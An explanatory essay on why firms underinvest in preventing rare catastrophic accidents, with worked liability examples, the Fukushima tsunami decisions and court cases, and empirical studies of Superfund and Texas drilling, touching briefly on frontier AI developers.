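# Why firms underinvest in preventing rare catastrophic accidents

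## What does it mean to spend too little on preventing a rare catastrophe?

Burns, small leaks and broken pumps happen every year on oil rigs and in chemical plants and nuclear reactors. An explosion that kills hundreds of people, or does more damage than the whole company is worth, may not happen once in a plant's working life. A catastrophic accident is one like this, very unlikely in any one year but very damaging when it happens. Economists, psychologists and sociologists have offered several reasons why firms would spend too little on preventing one. The law limits what a company's owners can lose, and managers move on to other jobs. Memories of past disasters fade, and a safeguard that works has no visible result. People inside a firm get used to breaking its safety rules when no harm follows. Competitors that go without safeguards also have lower costs.

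The same question has recently come up about frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) listed reasons from the economics of accidents why firms underinvest in prevention, and examined whether they apply to the AI industry. Trout favours compulsory insurance for AI risks and works at a company that underwrites them, but most of the reasons listed were identified decades before the industry existed.

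### Care, expected loss and underinvestment

Whether a firm spends too little on prevention depends on the standard used, and the usual one comes from the economics of accident law. Economists use "care" to mean whatever a firm spends or does to make an accident less likely or less severe. The expected loss from an accident is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. For example, a 10 percent chance of losing $100,000 is an expected loss of $10,000, which is the average loss per gamble if someone takes the same gamble many times. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, takes the social goal to be minimising the sum of the cost of care and the expected loss. If x is spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending and h the harm, the best x minimises x + p(x)h, and a firm that spends less than that spends too little.

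In Shavell's example, an accident does harm of 100. With no care, its probability is 15 percent, so the total expected cost to society is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and cuts the probability to 10 percent, for a total of 13. High care costs 6 and cuts it to 8 percent, for a total of 14. Moderate care is best because going from moderate to high costs another 3 but reduces the expected loss by only 2. A firm that takes high care is therefore spending too much, even though moderate care leaves a 10 percent chance of an accident.

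Underinvestment means spending less on prevention than would minimise the sum of prevention costs and expected losses to everyone affected. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, apply the same standard to catastrophes, arguing that society should reduce a risk until the cost of the next step equals its benefit. Two years after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, they still thought that banning deepwater drilling would often be a mistake.

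Harm includes deaths, so the expected-loss standard requires a money value for preventing them. Viscusi and Zeckhauser use about $9 million for each expected death, based on decisions in other areas of life. The standard also treats a certain loss of $10 million a year as equal to a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of losing $10 billion, though most people would much prefer the certain loss. *The Five Neglects* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 2010) points out that allowing for this dislike of risk would probably make prevention worth more. A firm that spends too little by the expected-loss standard would therefore probably fall even further short of a standard that allowed for it.

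This definition counts losses to "everyone affected", but a firm looking after its own interests counts only the losses it will bear itself. In Shavell's model, injurers who face no liability take no care, since care costs them money and brings them nothing. Injurers who must pay for all the harm they cause minimise the same sum as society, the cost of care plus the expected loss, and so choose the best level of care. Real firms are somewhere in between, depending on the law and on how much they own. So a firm can underinvest, by this definition, without anyone in it making a mistake.

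### A safeguard that costs $3 million a year

Suppose a plant has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that would do $10 billion of harm. The expected loss is $10 million a year. A safeguard costing $3 million a year would halve the chance, cutting the expected loss to $5 million a year. Together, the people affected would avoid $5 million a year in expected losses at a cost of $3 million, so the plant should have the safeguard.

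Now suppose the firm could pay only $1 billion. If the accident happens, the firm loses everything and goes bankrupt, and victims or taxpayers bear the other $9 billion of harm. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof because its assets cannot cover the harm. The safeguard saves this firm an average of $500,000 a year (half of one-thousandth of $1 billion), so turning it down at $3 million makes business sense. The safeguard would pay for itself only if the firm had more than $6 billion at stake.

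A much richer firm could make the same decision for a different reason. Suppose it could cover the full $10 billion, but the manager in charge believes the yearly chance of an accident is 1 in 10,000. The expected loss then appears to be $1 million a year and the saving, again, $500,000. The manager's estimate does not have to be exact, since anything above 6 in 10,000 would justify the safeguard, but this one is ten times too low.

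The two problems multiply if they occur together, as the last row here shows.

| Whose calculation | Yearly chance of an accident | Harm counted | Apparent saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected | 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $5 million |
| Firm that can pay only $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $500,000 |
| Manager who thinks the chance is lower | 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | $500,000 |
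| That manager, at the $1 billion firm | 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $50,000 |

A manager who knows the odds and works for a firm that can afford the safeguard can also decide not to buy it because they plan to leave in five years. Over that time, the safeguard lowers the chance of an accident from about 0.5 percent to about 0.25 percent. The manager would be spending $15 million, visible in every year's results, to prevent an accident in about one five-year tenure out of 400. Few managers stay for a plant's full forty-year life, over which the safeguard cuts the chance of an accident from about 3.9 percent to about 2 percent.

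Firms are even less likely to invest in safeguards that cost money up front. *Managing Catastrophic Risk* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2012) sets out the textbook rule, which is to invest if the cost is less than the sum of the expected yearly benefits, each discounted for the time it takes to arrive. A $40 million barrier that saved $5 million a year for twenty years would pass, since at a discount rate of 5 percent those savings are worth about $62 million today. Someone who counted only the first five years would value the savings at about $22 million and reject the barrier. Kunreuther and Heal describe the same habit in elected officials, under the label "Not in My Term of Office".

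### Not bearing the risk, and not seeing it

The $1 billion firm and the departing manager can both see the risk clearly, but each bears only a small part of it. Limited liability and short managerial tenure make up this family of explanations.

In the other family, the decision-maker misjudges the risk. One cause is disaster myopia, in which people underestimate the probability of a rare shock, and more so the longer ago the last one was. Another is the lack of feedback from accidents that never happen. A third is normalization of deviance, in which an organisation gradually comes to accept departures from its own safety standards because no disaster has followed. Kunreuther and Heal draw a similar distinction between behavioural biases and cases where declining to invest is economically rational.

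The distinction matters in practice because fixing one problem may do nothing to fix the other. The safeguard would still be worth only $500,000 to the $1 billion firm if it had a perfect estimate of the odds. Similarly, making the mistaken manager's firm liable for all the harm would not correct the manager's estimate, so the safeguard would still look worth only $500,000. But the first problem can contribute to the second, because estimating the chance of a rare accident takes time and money, and a firm that would pay for only a tenth of the harm has little reason to find out.

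The examples above don't settle how often people underestimate or ignore small chances. Kunreuther and Heal cite an experiment in which only 22 percent of subjects asked for any information about probabilities before making a decision about risk, and others in which many people offered nothing for insurance against an unlikely loss. These experiments tested individuals in laboratories, but professionals also neglect small risks. After the first attack on the World Trade Center in 1993, American insurers kept covering terrorism in most commercial policies without charging for it, and the attacks of September 2001 cost them and their reinsurers more than $35 billion.

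Some evidence suggests that people can also give rare dangers too much weight. Berger and colleagues describe a study in which law students said how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. When the cancer was described gruesomely, the students offered about as much to remove a risk ten times smaller. According to a Hoover Institution commentary on the Deepwater Horizon spill, economists disagree about whether people give rare, costly events too little attention or too much. To reconcile these findings, Berger and colleagues suggest that people give too much weight to dangers that are frightening or fresh in memory, and too little to dangers that nobody has lived through or can easily picture. If they are right, misjudgment should lead to underinvestment mainly in industries that have not yet had a disaster or had one long ago.

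Competition can make both problems worse. A firm that buys the safeguard spends $3 million a year that its rivals do not, and in almost every year the safeguard prevents no accident. This gives managers who already bear little of the risk another reason to skip it. And a firm whose managers sincerely believe the 1-in-10,000 figure can undercut one whose managers have the odds right, probably for decades, before an accident reveals the mistake.

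### Why frequent accidents are easier

A second plant might have the same expected loss from ten small accidents a year, each doing $1 million of harm for which the firm must pay. A safeguard costing $3 million a year would halve the number of accidents and save $5 million, as before. The firm would face few obstacles to buying it. It can afford a $1 million bill, and a manager who believed that accidents came once a year would discover the mistake within months. The savings would appear in the first year's accounts, while the manager who approved the spending is still there to take the credit. Trout makes a similar point about accidents that are both frequent and severe, arguing that overconfidence is less likely to persist among competing firms when disasters happen often.

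There may be no track record for estimating the odds of a rare accident. In the 1970s, a group of gas utilities wanted to build a liquefied natural gas terminal in California, and several interested parties commissioned their own risk studies. According to *Hazard Compensation and Incentive Systems* (1986), the estimates differed so much that they added to the conflict over whether the terminal was safe enough, and citizen groups used them to oppose it. Even a manager of such a plant who tried to assess the risk honestly might have found credible support for either a high or a low estimate.

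Past accidents are also a poor guide to how bad the next one could be. Viscusi and Zeckhauser stress that catastrophes have "fat-tailed" distributions, meaning that extreme cases occur far more often than a bell curve would imply and account for a large share of expected losses. The Exxon Valdez tanker spilled about 257,000 barrels of oil off Alaska in 1989. Deepwater Horizon released 4.9 million barrels, nearly twenty times as much. A company that had based its precautions on the Exxon Valdez spill would have failed to account for most of the harm from Deepwater Horizon. Insurers also base their prices on past losses, so a firm cannot count on them to price the risk reliably.

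It is hard to tell when a safeguard against a rare catastrophe has worked. Viscusi and Zeckhauser imagine that counterterrorism measures had cut the chance of another attack on the scale of September 2001 from 10 percent to 5 percent over the following decade. That would have been a major achievement, and nobody could have told whether the risk had fallen. They were writing about politicians, but a plant manager who halves a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident has the same difficulty showing that the risk fell.

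A statistical life is one that a decision puts at risk without anyone knowing whose it is. Losses of statistical lives are predictable when the number of deaths can be forecast fairly accurately, and unpredictable when most likely nobody dies but there is a small chance that many do. In *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones*, Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt (2017) argue that, for the same number of lives at stake, people usually take more care to prevent the predictable losses. They give two main reasons, which match the two families above: common methods of estimating low probabilities tend to give estimates that are too low, and decision-makers have rational incentives to act as if the probabilities were lower than they are. They find no ethical reason for the difference and call the result a market failure.

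Disasters attract a lot of attention. Smoking was killing some 400,000 Americans a year when Viscusi and Zeckhauser wrote, and they observe that nobody would call those deaths a catastrophe, whereas a natural disaster that killed as many would be a monumental one. But most of that attention comes after the disaster, so people can still spend too little on prevention. Berger and colleagues expect that people who judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind will spend too much after a disaster and too little before it.

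Lipsitch and colleagues add that a loss can be quite predictable for society even when each firm can't predict its own. If a thousand firms each owned a plant like the first one, a $10 billion accident would happen about once a year. Fitting the safeguard at every plant would cost $3 billion a year and save $5 billion, and a government could check this by counting accidents across the industry. A firm watching only its own plant would most likely see no accident in forty years, with or without the safeguard.

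## How can anyone tell that a firm has spent too little?

Howard Kunreuther, co-author of *Managing Catastrophic Risk*, told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, that organisations such as chemical firms and airlines do not invest enough in security. His examples included Union Carbide's disaster at Bhopal and the fall of Barings Bank. But disasters alone don't prove that firms spend too little, because some accidents will happen even if every firm spends the right amount. If a thousand plants like the one in the earlier example all fitted the $3 million safeguard, each would still have a 1-in-2,000 chance of an accident every year, so on average there would be an accident at one of the plants about every two years.

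A clean record is no better as evidence, because even a plant without the safeguard will probably never have an accident.

### Hindsight and selection

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked volunteers about a city that could take precautions against a flood. Three quarters of those who had to decide in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precautions. Others read similar evidence knowing that a flood had happened, and most of them judged the city negligent for not taking them. Instructions meant to counter the bias made no significant difference.

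Another problem with accident inquiries is that they study only the firms that had accidents. Suppose investigators find a shelved warning memo at nine of ten plants that exploded. If nine in ten plants that never exploded have a similar memo, the memos don't explain why the ten exploded. Inquiries rarely check the plants that didn't explode. Even after a shock has happened, it may be unclear whether a firm had taken too much risk, as the economists Guttentag and Herring conceded about banks whose exposure to rare shocks they thought excessive.

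Evidence is better when it can be judged without knowing that an accident happened. One kind is a document, written beforehand, in which a firm rejects a safeguard that was cheap given its own estimate of the risk. Another is a change in the law or in a firm's finances that alters its safety spending while the hazard stays the same. Suppose the owner of the plant cancelled the safeguard the year after a new law capped its liability at $1 billion. The decisions to adopt the safeguard and then to cancel it could not both be right, because the chance of an accident and the harm to everyone affected had not changed. Working out which was wrong would still take an estimate of the risk. Economists have looked for such changes in liability law. Some managers have also described at length how they treat unlikely dangers.

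### The tsunami calculation at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and knocked out its power supply, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), left an unusually full record of what it had known beforehand. The Tokyo High Court reviewed much of that record in a June 2025 judgment.

In July 2002 a government earthquake research body concluded that a large tsunami-causing earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, on the seabed off the northeast coast. It put the chance of one in any given stretch, such as the one off Fukushima, at about 6 percent in thirty years. The estimate rested on three earthquakes in 400 years, none off Fukushima. The body later rated the reliability of its figures for location and probability as C, on a scale from A to D.

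That August, the nuclear regulator asked TEPCO to calculate what such an earthquake would do to the plant. A TEPCO engineer resisted for about forty minutes. The company agreed only to include the scenario in a longer study of tsunami probabilities, and the regulator did not object.

TEPCO finally commissioned the calculation in January 2008, while it was rechecking the plant against new earthquake guidelines. Its contractor took a model of an 1896 earthquake farther north, moved it to the position off Fukushima that was worst for the plant, and calculated by March that the tsunami would reach 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site. TEPCO had assumed a maximum of 5.7 metres. Reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above the reference level, so the water there would have been nearly six metres deep. The plant had no protection against a wave that came over that ground.

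On 10 June 2008 the engineers presented the result to Sakae Muto, deputy head of the nuclear division. They told him that keeping the water out with a wall alone would take one about 10 metres high, on ground already 10 metres above sea level. With an offshore breakwater, a wall of about 3 metres would be enough. The High Court gave no price for either option, but the government committee that investigated the accident reported in 2011 that TEPCO staff had expected a breakwater to cost tens of billions of yen (hundreds of millions of dollars) and take about four years.

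The engineers mainly argued that the regulator's reviewers would insist on the 2002 assessment. They did not believe a wave was imminent, and they told Muto that the assessment gave no clear grounds for its conclusion, though they couldn't rule that conclusion out scientifically. At the end of July Muto decided to refer the question to the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, which had written the industry's standard method for estimating tsunamis. The plan allowed about three years to revise that method, and TEPCO would use the old one in the meantime.

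Outside experts heard the plan and did not object. Some doubted that such a wave would ever come, though one told TEPCO that it would need positive evidence to disregard the assessment. At Japan Atomic Power, which ran the Tokai No. 2 plant farther south, someone asked in an internal meeting whether it was all right to put things off like this. The company followed TEPCO's approach to the regulatory review, but by September 2009 it had also built an embankment from mud left over from other groundwork and fitted flood doors and shutters. The High Court noted that these works did not make the buildings watertight.

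In February 2009 a manager told a meeting of TEPCO's top executives that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres was possible, and no one asked where the figure came from.

### The executives in court

Shareholders sued five former TEPCO executives on the company's behalf. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company ¥13.3 trillion (about $97 billion). The judges called Muto's decision "unforgivable", as The Asahi Shimbun reported in *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), and found that TEPCO could have made the main buildings and equipment watertight in about two years, in time for the tsunami. They cleared the fifth executive, whose failure to act began only around July 2010, when it was probably too late to prevent the accident.

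The High Court reversed the ruling in June 2025. It held that the executives could be liable only if they could have foreseen a wave above the 10-metre ground, based on what people knew before the accident. The evidence also had to be strong enough to justify shutting the plant. The judges reasoned that any danger real enough to oblige the executives to act would also have obliged them to keep the plant shut until the work was finished, since the wave could come before then.

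That standard was hard to meet. TEPCO's two Fukushima plants generated about 23 percent of the electricity its region used, and fuel for the replacement power would have cost more than ten times as much per kilowatt-hour. The court decided that an assessment rated C for reliability, on which seismologists disagreed, did not meet the standard. It also thought that, before 2011, no company would have relied on watertight buildings alone against a wave of that height.

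The shareholders' case then went to the Supreme Court. The law professor Hamabe sided with the District Court in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima* (2025), arguing that the executives had received a proper warning and then looked for other expert opinions that justified delay.

The prosecution of three of the executives for professional negligence also failed. The Tokyo District Court acquitted them in 2019 and the High Court upheld the acquittals in 2023, according to *News Watch*, published by the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC. The Supreme Court upheld two of the acquittals in March 2025, after the third defendant had died.

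TEPCO is in a different position, because Japanese law makes a nuclear operator pay for the damage whether or not it was at fault. In September 2026 the Osaka District Court ordered it to pay about ¥90 million to 103 people in a suit over the evacuations (Jiji Press, *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations*, 2026). The court cleared the government, finding a substantial possibility that the accident could have happened anyway.

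Hindsight may partly explain why the two shareholder rulings differed. The presiding District Court judge had visited the ruined plant in 2021, and one of the shareholders' lawyers thought the visit might explain the ruling's strong wording. The High Court tried harder to judge the case from the standpoint of 2008. But its ruling doesn't settle whether TEPCO spent enough, because a safeguard can be worth buying even when the danger is far too unlikely to justify closing a power plant.

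### Was the protection worth its price?

We can roughly calculate the most that complete protection could have been worth by assuming that a wave above the 10-metre ground would have done the ¥13.3 trillion of damage that the District Court counted, and that the plant had twenty years left to run. With no discounting, the result depends almost entirely on whose estimate of the probability of such a wave one uses.

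| Source of the odds | Chance per year | Expected loss per year | Over twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEPCO's contractor, 2004 | about 1 in 100,000 | ¥133 million | ¥2.7 billion |
| The same contractor, in a report delivered just after the accident | about 1 in 10,000 | ¥1.3 billion | ¥27 billion |
| The government assessment of 2002, if every such earthquake flooded the site | about 1 in 500 | ¥27 billion | ¥530 billion |

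A breakwater costing tens of billions of yen would not be worth its cost on the 2004 odds, would be a close call on the later odds, and would easily be worth it on the government's. The government row overstates the danger, because the 15.7-metre result assumed the worst conditions for the plant, and many earthquakes in that stretch would have caused a smaller wave. The 2004 estimate already gave 50% weight to the view that such earthquakes could happen anywhere along the trench. However, its method was still experimental, and the ¥13.3 trillion leaves out harm that money can't compensate for. TEPCO's own figures therefore don't clearly show that putting off the breakwater was underinvestment.

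TEPCO's failure to take cheaper measures is harder to defend. When it eventually ordered the calculation that the regulator had asked for in 2002, the contractor needed only a couple of months. Doing the calculation in 2002 would have left more than eight years to act on the result. The shareholders also argued for an emergency power source on higher ground, according to the Taipei Times (2025). If generators and flood doors would have prevented the meltdowns and cost less than ¥2.7 billion, they were worth buying even at the lowest odds in the table. The District Court thought watertight buildings would have been enough. The High Court doubted that anyone would have chosen them without a wall, but the operator of Tokai No. 2 had at least started taking precautions with the means available.

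### What managers say about their own firms

Kunreuther and Michael Useem, also of Wharton, led a team that spent five years interviewing executives and risk managers at more than 100 S&P 500 companies about how they think about disasters before and after they happen. A partnership between Wharton and the insurer Travelers funded the work, according to Kunreuther and Useem (2023). Drawing on the interviews, Ballesteros and Kunreuther (2018) reported in *Organizational Decision Making Under Uncertainty Shocks* that many companies took major preventive steps only after a severe disaster. Several managers had never considered how an earthquake could affect their worldwide operations until the 2011 earthquake in Japan. One technology company had not planned for all seven production lines in a plant stopping at once. After the earthquake, it spent $400 million on equipment and structural work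 so that its Japanese plants could withstand stronger shocks.

Ballesteros and Kunreuther think many managers ignore an event, however bad it would be, if they believe its chance of happening next year is below some threshold, such as 1 percent. A manager with that rule would ignore an accident with a 1-in-1,000 chance, even if it would do $10 billion of harm and the safeguard were nearly free. The suggested remedy is to state the chance over a longer period. Knowledge at Wharton gives the example of a 1-in-100 yearly chance, which becomes more than 1 in 5 over twenty-five years.

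The interview meant to illustrate the threshold doesn't quite match it. A risk manager at an oil company said that any event that could cost $100 million went to regional leaders, and anything that could plausibly kill someone went to the top team. That rule sorts dangers by severity, so it should bring rare catastrophes to the leaders' attention.

A company that buys protection after a disaster may not have been neglectful before it, since a sensible company also spends more when it learns that a danger is greater than it thought. Managers who look back on what they failed to consider are also open to hindsight bias. The interviews mostly concern storms, earthquakes and financial crises that hurt the company itself, rather than harm to its neighbours. But a company has strong reasons to protect its own factories, so if it overlooks dangers to them, it seems unlikely to be more careful about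 dangers to other people.

### Protection that costs too much

Some of the same interviews suggest that companies can overreact. Ballesteros and Kunreuther warn that managers with a disaster fresh in mind may buy protection that a systematic analysis would not support. After Deepwater Horizon, one oil company left deepwater drilling altogether because it concluded that it could not survive a spill of that size. That may have been prudent for the company, but whether it was best for everyone affected depends on what the oil was worth and how likely such a spill was. The risk manager who described the decision spoke only about survival.

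The best-known evidence of overspending comes from comparing the cost of saving lives in different ways. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Adams and colleagues, 1995) collected estimates for measures in the United States. The median cost of saving one year of life was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. Moving money from the most expensive controls to the cheapest medical measures would have saved many more lives.

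Most of the toxin controls dealt with small, steady risks of cancer, so they are weak evidence about explosions and meltdowns. Aviation is a closer comparison. The median cost for Federal Aviation Administration measures was only $23,000, which suggests that strict rules for an industry people fear aren't necessarily wasteful.

Japan after Fukushima is a more direct example. The country shut down its other reactors and burned fossil fuels instead, which raised the price of electricity. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates that people used less heating as a result, and that this caused more deaths in cold weather than the accident itself had caused. The High Court judges had a similar harm in mind when they asked for strong evidence before a shutdown.

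In both the toxin rules and the Japanese shutdown, governments set the level of protection, often under pressure from a frightened public, so neither case is much evidence of what firms do when the decision is their own. To show that firms in general underinvest, someone would need to choose a sample of firms without regard to whether they had accidents, then compare their safety spending with good estimates of the odds of an accident. Such estimates hardly exist for rare accidents, as the three rows for Fukushima suggest.

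So "systematically" is too strong if it means that most firms in hazardous industries spend too little on every rare danger. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that firms left to themselves tend to neglect dangers they have not lived through, including some that would be cheap to reduce. The interviews suggest this, and so does TEPCO's delay of more than five years in ordering a short calculation. It is easier to test whether firms also spend less because other people would bear the harm, since legislatures and courts sometimes change who has to pay.

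## Does a firm pay for all the harm it could cause?

Most large businesses are companies with limited liability. If such a company can't pay its debts, its shareholders lose the money they put in, but creditors can't go after their houses or savings for the rest. Claims from a catastrophic accident are also debts of the company. When they exceed what it owns, it goes bankrupt, and the victims share what is left with its other creditors. Banks that lent against a particular plant or ship are usually repaid from that property first.

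Without limited liability, few people would buy shares in a company that one accident could bankrupt. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2018) notes that the rule often gets credit for economic growth and the development of capital markets. But it also lets the owners of a dangerous plant keep all of its profits in an ordinary year while bearing only part of the loss from a catastrophic accident. The same goes for any AI developer whose systems could do more harm than the company is worth.

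Owners can have much less at stake than the firm's total assets. If a firm has $1 billion of property and owes $800 million, its owners lose $200 million when it goes bankrupt. The lenders could lose the other $800 million, so they have some reason to ask about safety, but they too can lose only what they lent.

### How a firm's assets limit its care

The $1 billion firm described earlier could only accept or reject one safeguard. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) works out how much care such a firm would take if it could choose any amount. The best amount for society is still the x that minimises x + p(x)L, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident and L is the harm an accident would cause. Under strict liability, a firm must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was, but a firm whose assets y are smaller than L can't pay more than y. If it is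 risk-neutral, meaning that it considers only average costs, it minimises x + p(x)y instead. An extra dollar of care lowers p(x) by the same amount in both sums, but this reduces expected costs by less for the firm because y is smaller than L, so the firm stops spending sooner.

Suppose a plant has a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that does $10 billion of harm, and each extra $1 million a year spent on care cuts that chance by about 39 percent. The chance of an accident is then p(x) = 0.01 exp(−x/2), where x is spending on care in millions of dollars a year. More care is worth buying until the expected loss falls to $2 million a year. A firm with assets of y million dollars that counts only those assets as its possible loss reaches this point when p(x)y = 2. It therefore spends 2 ln(y/200) million dollars a year on care, or nothing if it has $200 million or less.

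| Firm's assets | Care per year | Yearly chance of an accident | Firm's own cost per year, including expected liability | Cost per year to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion (enough to pay in full) | $7.8 million | 0.02% | $9.8 million | $9.8 million |
| $1 billion | $3.2 million | 0.2% | $5.2 million | $23.2 million |
| $200 million | none | 1% | $2 million | $100 million |

The $1 billion firm spends about 40 percent of the ideal amount, which makes its accident ten times as likely as it would be with ideal spending. The $200 million firm spends nothing because even the first dollar of care would save it no more than a dollar. Shavell proved more generally that under strict liability, firms with assets below some level take no care, and above that level care rises with assets. The exact numbers depend on the formula, and if the first precautions were very cheap and effective,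 poor firms would take some.

Limited assets also affect whether a firm runs the plant at all. If the plant earned $7 million a year before accident costs, the $1 billion firm would go ahead, since care and expected liability would cost it only $5.2 million. But even with ideal care, the plant would cost society $9.8 million a year, so it would be better not to build it. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses because the utility has only $100 million to lose.

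### Negligence and insurance

Under the negligence rule, a firm pays for an accident only if it took less care than the law required. Suppose the courts require the ideal level, $7.8 million a year. A firm that spends that much owes nothing even if the plant explodes. The $1 billion firm would still rather spend $3.2 million and risk having to pay, because its total cost is then only $5.2 million. But any firm with more than about $3.7 billion would comply, even if it could not cover the harm. Under strict liability, a firm with $3.7 billion would spend only $5.8 million. Shavell shows more generally that some firms that would take too little care under strict liability take the ideal level under negligence, because taking the required care removes their liability instead of just making it less likely.

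For this to work, the courts have to know what ideal care is. Two Japanese courts disagreed about what TEPCO's executives should have done before the Fukushima accident, even though both had the company's records. A firm that meets the standard also leaves its neighbours to bear the remaining $2 million a year in expected losses, so it may run plants that are not worth the risk.

Insurance could make up for the missing assets, but the firms that most need it have little reason to buy it. Shavell describes someone with $30,000 who could end up owing $100,000. For this person, 70% of the premium for full coverage would go toward $70,000 that they would never have to pay if uninsured. In his model, risk-neutral firms that can't cover the harm buy no insurance. Firms that dislike risk buy it under strict liability only if their assets exceed a certain level. For the $1 billion firm in the example,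 ideal care and full insurance would cost $9.8 million a year, compared with $5.2 million for going uninsured.

A government could make full insurance compulsory. If the insurer can observe how careful the firm is, it can charge less for more care, and the firm will choose the ideal level. If the insurer can't, care doesn't reduce the premium, so the firm has no reason to take any. The yearly chance of an accident at the $1 billion firm would then rise to 1 percent, five times what it was with no insurance. But the premium would be $100 million a year, and few firms would keep the plant open at that price. Real insurers can observe some kinds of care better than others. Shavell suggests that they can easily check whether a firm has installed a safety device, but may not be able to tell how well it trains its operators.

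Another option is to ban firms without enough assets from running dangerous plants. Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this would also keep out some firms whose activities are worth the risk. A $10 billion minimum would exclude the $1 billion firm even if the plant's earnings far exceeded its expected harm.

### Can a firm with too little money take too much care?

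In some later models of the same problem, firms spend too much on care. Shavell assumed that taking care did not use up money that could otherwise go to victims, as when a driver watches the road more closely. The economist Beard showed in 1990 that firms may take too much care when they pay for it in cash. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, explain that if an accident would take everything the firm has, victims can't collect the money it has already spent on care. If the probability of an accident is p, the firm would have lost each of those dollars anyway with probability p, so a dollar of care has an expected cost to the firm of only 1 − p dollars. When an accident is likely, this discount can outweigh the incentive to take too little care that comes from having limited assets.

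For a rare accident, the discount is tiny. If the probability is 1 percent, a dollar of care still costs the firm 99 cents. Shavell made the same point in a footnote. In the plant example, a firm would overspend only if its assets fell within a range about $2 million wide, just above $10 billion, and then by at most about $400 a year.

Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, found another limit on this effect. Firms may take too much care only through measures that make an accident less likely, not through measures that make it less harmful. A firm that expects an accident to bankrupt it may even put too much into the first kind and drop the second altogether. For the $1 billion firm, an emergency system that cut the harm from $10 billion to $5 billion would save nothing, because the firm would go bankrupt either way. Firms that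 could not survive an accident should therefore be especially likely to neglect containment and emergency planning.

Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest also count a firm as judgment-proof if a statute limits its liability. A company with $50 billion and liability capped at $1 billion would have the same reason to skimp on care as a company that had only $1 billion.

### Parent companies and toxic waste

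A rich company can limit its liability by putting a dangerous plant into a subsidiary, a separate company whose shares it owns. If the subsidiary goes bankrupt, the parent normally loses only what the subsidiary was worth. Akey and Appel used a change in American law to test whether this protection affects how companies run their plants.

The 1980 Superfund law makes the owners and operators of toxic sites pay to clean them up. For years, federal courts disagreed about when a parent company counted as an operator. In some parts of the country, a parent had to pay if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. In others, it usually had to pay only if it had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests, so parents anywhere in the country could supervise their subsidiaries in the normal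 way without having to pay for the cleanup. The ruling gave new protection to parents in the stricter regions but changed little elsewhere.

Akey and Appel compared plants in the two sets of regions from 1994 to 2003, using the chemical releases that plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Their data covered 6,953 parent companies, with an average of nearly three plants each. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic releases into the ground by 5 to 9 percent relative to the others. They also became 15 to 17 percent less likely to report changes to equipment or production processes that would cut pollution. Output and employment hardly changed, so the extra pollution seems to have come from less prevention rather than more production.

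Plants with no parent company showed no increase, which makes it less likely that something else in those regions caused it. The increase was greatest among subsidiaries least able to pay their debts, as the theory predicts, and among those whose parent was close to financial distress. The comparison covers only eleven regional courts, a small number for this kind of statistical analysis, but the result held when Akey and Appel left out any one of them.

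Some companies had a lot to gain from the ruling. A Superfund cleanup costs $43 million on average, but the EPA has claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical and $3.6 billion from the mining company Asarco. Both went bankrupt, and the agency recovered only a fraction of its claims.

### Oil and gas wells in Texas

In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring oil and gas drillers to have private insurance for damage they could not pay for themselves. The requirement took effect at each firm's next licence renewal from March 2002, in a month the state had already assigned. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the change to measure how much it had mattered that drillers could escape these costs through bankruptcy.

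About 16 percent of firms, most of them small, left the industry in the first year, at least 5 percentage points more than otherwise expected. Departing firms had often left behind "orphan" wells, which have no owner to seal them. The number of orphan wells per drilling lease fell by 65 percent, according to Boomhower's online appendix to the article. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) attributes this fall to small drillers and reports that large ones changed little. Some small drillers improved their practices, and those with the worst records tended to close. This fits Shavell's point that limited assets allow some firms to stay in business when they should not.

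Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well out of control, are the outcome studied that comes closest to a catastrophic accident. Deepwater Horizon began with one. After the law passed, blowouts in Texas fell by 69 percent relative to the number of active drilling rigs. Measured against neighbouring Louisiana, the fall was 51 percent, with a wide margin of error. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual firms, so small drillers' responsibility for the change is less clear than it is for violations.

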